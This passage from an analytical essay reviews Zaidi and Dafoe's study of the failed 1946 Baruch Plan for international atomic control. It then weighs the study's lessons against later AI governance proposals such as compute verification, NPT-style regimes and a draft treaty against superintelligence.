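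Secrecy also misled the military. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, with half the bombs held in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 196 in one place as the number the planners required and in another as the number they thought they had. A requirement is weaker evidence that the planners didn't know the size of the stockpile. Clearer evidence comes from Curtis LeMay, a senior air force general, who complained that his service could not plan properly without knowing the stockpile, and from Truman, who was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small it was.

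Groves could be careless as well. In August 1945 he supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had made the bomb, partly to justify the cost. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to be wary of expanding secrecy and to bring technical experts and a wide range of opinions into strategic decisions. They accept that secrecy sometimes helps, such as when a hawkish public would punish a leader for a conciliatory gesture. They also warn that cooperation has drawbacks. Talks could have revealed how small the American stockpile was, and Byrnes offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow in 1945.

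Some people preferred to preserve the monopoly by force. Several American generals favoured preventive war, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten it. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum: Moscow could accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe think this did not happen because the public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them. Overconfidence probably helped too, since officials who expected a long monopoly saw no hurry to attack. Groves's mistake may therefore have made war less likely as well as agreement. (Zaidi and Dafoe also have Truman considering a strike after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953, but he had left office that January.)

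### Was failure inevitable?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Staging and inspection were problems, and American officials also wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet army they could not match in Europe. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

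Soviet documents released in 2020 fit this view. The introduction to Digital Archive's collection of them, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. That does not prove they would have refused every offer.

Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that only very different circumstances might have led to success. If Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have accepted a junior position in the world. The United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or their leaders might have worried far more about a long arms race. If the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces,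 they could more easily have made matching concessions, which would have removed much of the staging problem. Most grimly, the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the advice in the rest of the paper, because if the plan would have failed anyway, the episode is not evidence that less secrecy or shrewder scientists would have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe partly anticipate this problem. They call the case a single observation and ask readers to learn from how people formed beliefs and made decisions, not from the outcome. By that standard, the lesson about secrecy is the strongest, because readers can compare Groves's prediction with the date of the Soviet test. The advice on winning over officials and the public is harder to judge, because no agreement followed.

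The historian Shane Maddock gives a harsher explanation, that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe mention this view in a footnote, but think Baruch more likely had several motives, including a wish for credit, caution about Soviet cheating and a desire to protect private industry. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The veto clause supports Maddock's view, since it gained the United States little and was likely to provoke a refusal, but Baruch may simply have believed in it. The two accounts also overlap, because Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda, and Baruch did not present his plan until that June.

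## How far do these lessons apply to AI, and who has used them?

In the twentieth century, people tried to govern several technologies internationally, including aviation, chemical and biological weapons, the internet and atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe chose atomic energy to compare with AI because governments recognised the bomb as powerful as soon as it appeared and made policy on that basis. Its sudden arrival also set off a rich public debate, partly about ethics, and many influential people thought it threatened humanity's existence. States competed over it, and the science behind it was complex and changing quickly. All but the last of these reasons are about how people reacted to the technology, so the comparison does not depend on AI closely resembling atomic energy as a technology.

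Zaidi and Dafoe are frank about where the comparison fails.

| | Atomic energy | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments paid for it and controlled it | Mostly private companies, likely to carry on whatever governments do |
| Openness | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | International, widely held and public |
| Economic use | Uncertain value, few sites | Already in use around the world, with lower barriers to entry |
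| Visibility of danger | Easy to grasp after the destruction of two cities | Subtle, dependent on theory or seemingly fantastic |
| Accidents | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments; supplies are easier to control | Harder in both respects |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious plateau |
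| Setting | Just after a catastrophic war, between allies with incompatible systems and little knowledge of each other | No such war; less directly opposed interests and more shared information |

The rows on verification and strategic value describe a later period of the nuclear age than the one the paper covers. In 1946 there were no intercontinental missiles to count, neither side could watch the other's programme from a distance, and neither had a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. In those two respects AI is more like the atomic energy of 1946 than the table suggests.

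### One case, seen mostly from one side

Zaidi and Dafoe call the episode a single observation because one large shock could have changed the result, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence of how often such plans would fail. They recommend studying the decisions within the episode, which is a reasonable way to learn how secrecy or domestic politics affects a government, but the episode is still only one case.

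The same few people made most of the decisions, within about two years and under the same secrecy rules. A second case would help more. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest in a footnote that the next best analogy may be the campaign for international control of aviation, and cite Zaidi's 2011 article on it, but they do not compare the two cases.

The thin Soviet evidence makes the paper less useful for thinking about China. It covers a lot about how the leading country talks itself into or out of making an offer, but much less about how a rival judges that offer, which an American negotiator would most need to know.

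### What has changed since 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT, and the assessment that follows rests on later evidence, not on anything they have said.

The difference in openness has narrowed. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, write that AI researchers once made most of their papers and code public but have become less open because of worries about misuse. A proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would go much further by securing the algorithms and data that AI organisations already hold. The paper cites as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. AI is still far from completely secret, since anyone can download capable models such as DeepSeek-R1.

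More secrecy makes the history of the 1940s more relevant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, because without them countries may suspect each other of hiding AI projects. But reassuring a rival requires openness, at least about what projects exist, and this conflicts with the secrecy needed to keep dangerous methods from spreading.

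Private companies still do most of the work on AI. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. Researchers disagree about whether this makes control harder, as Zaidi and Dafoe assumed. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that governments can fine companies billions of dollars, while states often break treaties without any comparable penalty. Chesterman is less hopeful, because he thinks that governments' lawyers are no match for those of technology companies and that international organisations are badly designed for dealing with private firms. Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that the companies' lead will last, because states may notice it and try to catch up.

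The danger is more widely recognised than in 2021, but AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. In one of the more alarming examples, a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used an AI system to search for toxic molecules. In a few hours it found 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. But the molecules existed only on a computer, and the result frightened specialists more than the public. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), suggests that fear of economic and social disruption may also create room for regulation. That fear could well produce new laws, but not necessarily ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

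Relations between the great powers now look more like those of 1946 than Zaidi and Dafoe expected. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and people in government and industry commonly describe AI as a race. The same column calls for the two countries to agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty", a phrase that would have seemed odd for a commercial technology a few years earlier. An important difference is that the United States had a monopoly in 1946, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. This should make an agreement easier to arrange, since Zaidi and Dafoe thought equality would have removed much of the difficulty over who goes first.

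Verification is still hard, but chips are now an obvious place to start. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. For this reason Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons, which is nearly the opposite of Zaidi and Dafoe's view. But Zaidi and Dafoe were partly thinking of the disruption to industry, and they may still be right about that. If ordinary businesses come to depend on the same chips as dangerous projects, restricting the chips will be very expensive. Algorithms are even harder to control because people can copy or steal them. There is also little time to build an inspection system. The nuclear one took decades to build and still has significant gaps, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

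### Who has used the work?

John Thornhill wrote about the working paper in the Financial Times in 2021. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen posted its abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, and called it "exactly the kind of work people should be doing". He did not discuss the paper's argument, so he was praising the project more than endorsing any of its lessons.

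Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, gives a fuller academic discussion in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the brief post-war support for extreme proposals and on the harm that secrecy can do.

She compares Zaidi and Dafoe's views on secrecy with those of two other writers. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader. Ord's point fits well with Zaidi and Dafoe's, since the same secrecy that failed to stop Soviet spies misled American planners.

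Hatz also defends the nuclear analogy against its critics, who mostly raise differences that Zaidi and Dafoe had already listed. She argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It gives people concepts for describing a rivalry, and learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This last use deserves some caution, because the events of 1946 show only that a government can officially propose international ownership of a technology, not that rival governments will accept it.

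Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, cites Zaidi's book in a footnote on the plans to internationalise air power between the wars. He considers these plans one of the few early cases of a broad call to limit the spread of a technology because people thought it dangerous in itself. This leaves out part of Zaidi's account, in which the campaigners also wanted an international body to use the aircraft. In the main text, Trager compares the Soviet refusal of strict monitoring in 1946 with the likely attitude of some states to inspections of autonomous weapons. He concludes that it may be better to let a few powers have the technology and give them reasons to stop others from getting it. He does not cite Zaidi for this argument.

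Chesterman, who reviewed the book, thinks the old outlook survives in proposals for global experts to govern AI. He himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw no political will for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency.

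All of this is scholarship or commentary. None of it shows that a government or an AI company has acted on Zaidi's work.

### Two recent proposals

People designing agreements on AI tend to look to a later, more successful precedent than the Baruch Plan. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI. Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. The treaty therefore avoided the hardest problem of 1946, which was getting a great power to give up the bomb.

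Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this approach with two more demanding ones. Trager, one of the three authors, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and was GovAI's international governance lead. He already knew Zaidi's book, but the article cites none of Zaidi's work, so there is no good reason to credit Zaidi with its conclusions.

They call their first option "NPT+". A small club of states would have the most powerful AI, agree on norms for using it, and share the economic benefits with everyone else. They think this is the most feasible option because it lets the great powers keep their advantages and needs less intrusive inspection. But it does little about competition inside the club. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their warheads partly because extra warheads were worth little once both could retaliate. If more powerful AI is always worth having,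 club members will keep taking risks to get it.

A second option is to set limits on AI development and verify that everyone obeys them, including the great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States banned biological weapons when nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and even then the treaty had no verification provisions and the Soviet Union broke it. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences, then left it once the technology began to look workable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound both superpowers and included inspections, but both had other missiles they could use instead.

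The third option, an international monopoly, comes directly from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept the report's argument that inspectors should not have to judge whether work under national control is safe or dangerous. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. They admit that this might still mean tracking chips inside each country, and that one state might take control of the body and use it against the others.

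Emery-Xu and colleagues deal with the obstacles of 1946 mainly by turning them into questions that the designers of any system of verified limits must answer. The first three are how soon others would detect a violation, how soon the violator could finish, and whether anyone could stop it in time. The other two are where each great power would stand if the system collapsed, and how to move to the system from the present. The American plans of 1946 did badly on these last two. For a monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving several powers a digital key, so that no large training run could start without their consent, and putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them. Soviet leaders feared this kind of exposure in 1946, but it may be easier to accept when the target belongs to an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not say which approach is best, because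 they think it is too early to tell.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do choose, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their main reference list does not include Zaidi either.

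Their draft, published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would find and register existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

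The draft would also ban some research, because inspectors who counted only chips would gradually lose control as algorithms improved. This reason has no close parallel in the plans of 1946. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer have to ask for approval.

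Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's, but their demands on the great powers are much closer to the plans of 1946. The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their bombs, whereas their agreement would stop the United States and China from developing the technology further. Emery-Xu and colleagues could find no precedent for this kind of agreement. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that the danger is also unprecedented, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. They acknowledge that the political will did not exist when they wrote.

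The order of concessions is less of a problem for them than it was for Baruch. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to hand over a finished weapon while its rival waited. They also propose to start with transparency and confidence-building and add the more demanding restrictions later. Part of the problem remains, because the United States would give up its lead, and whichever country had the better chips and researchers would be ahead again if the agreement broke down.

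They also partly address the lack of a trusted referee. The United States and China would each check the other's compliance through their own intelligence services as well as through the coalition. But inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, which the authors admit could leak sensitive information. The agreement would also allow members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed. A register of every large data centre would then help members choose targets as well as check compliance, as a survey of Soviet uranium mines would have in 1946.
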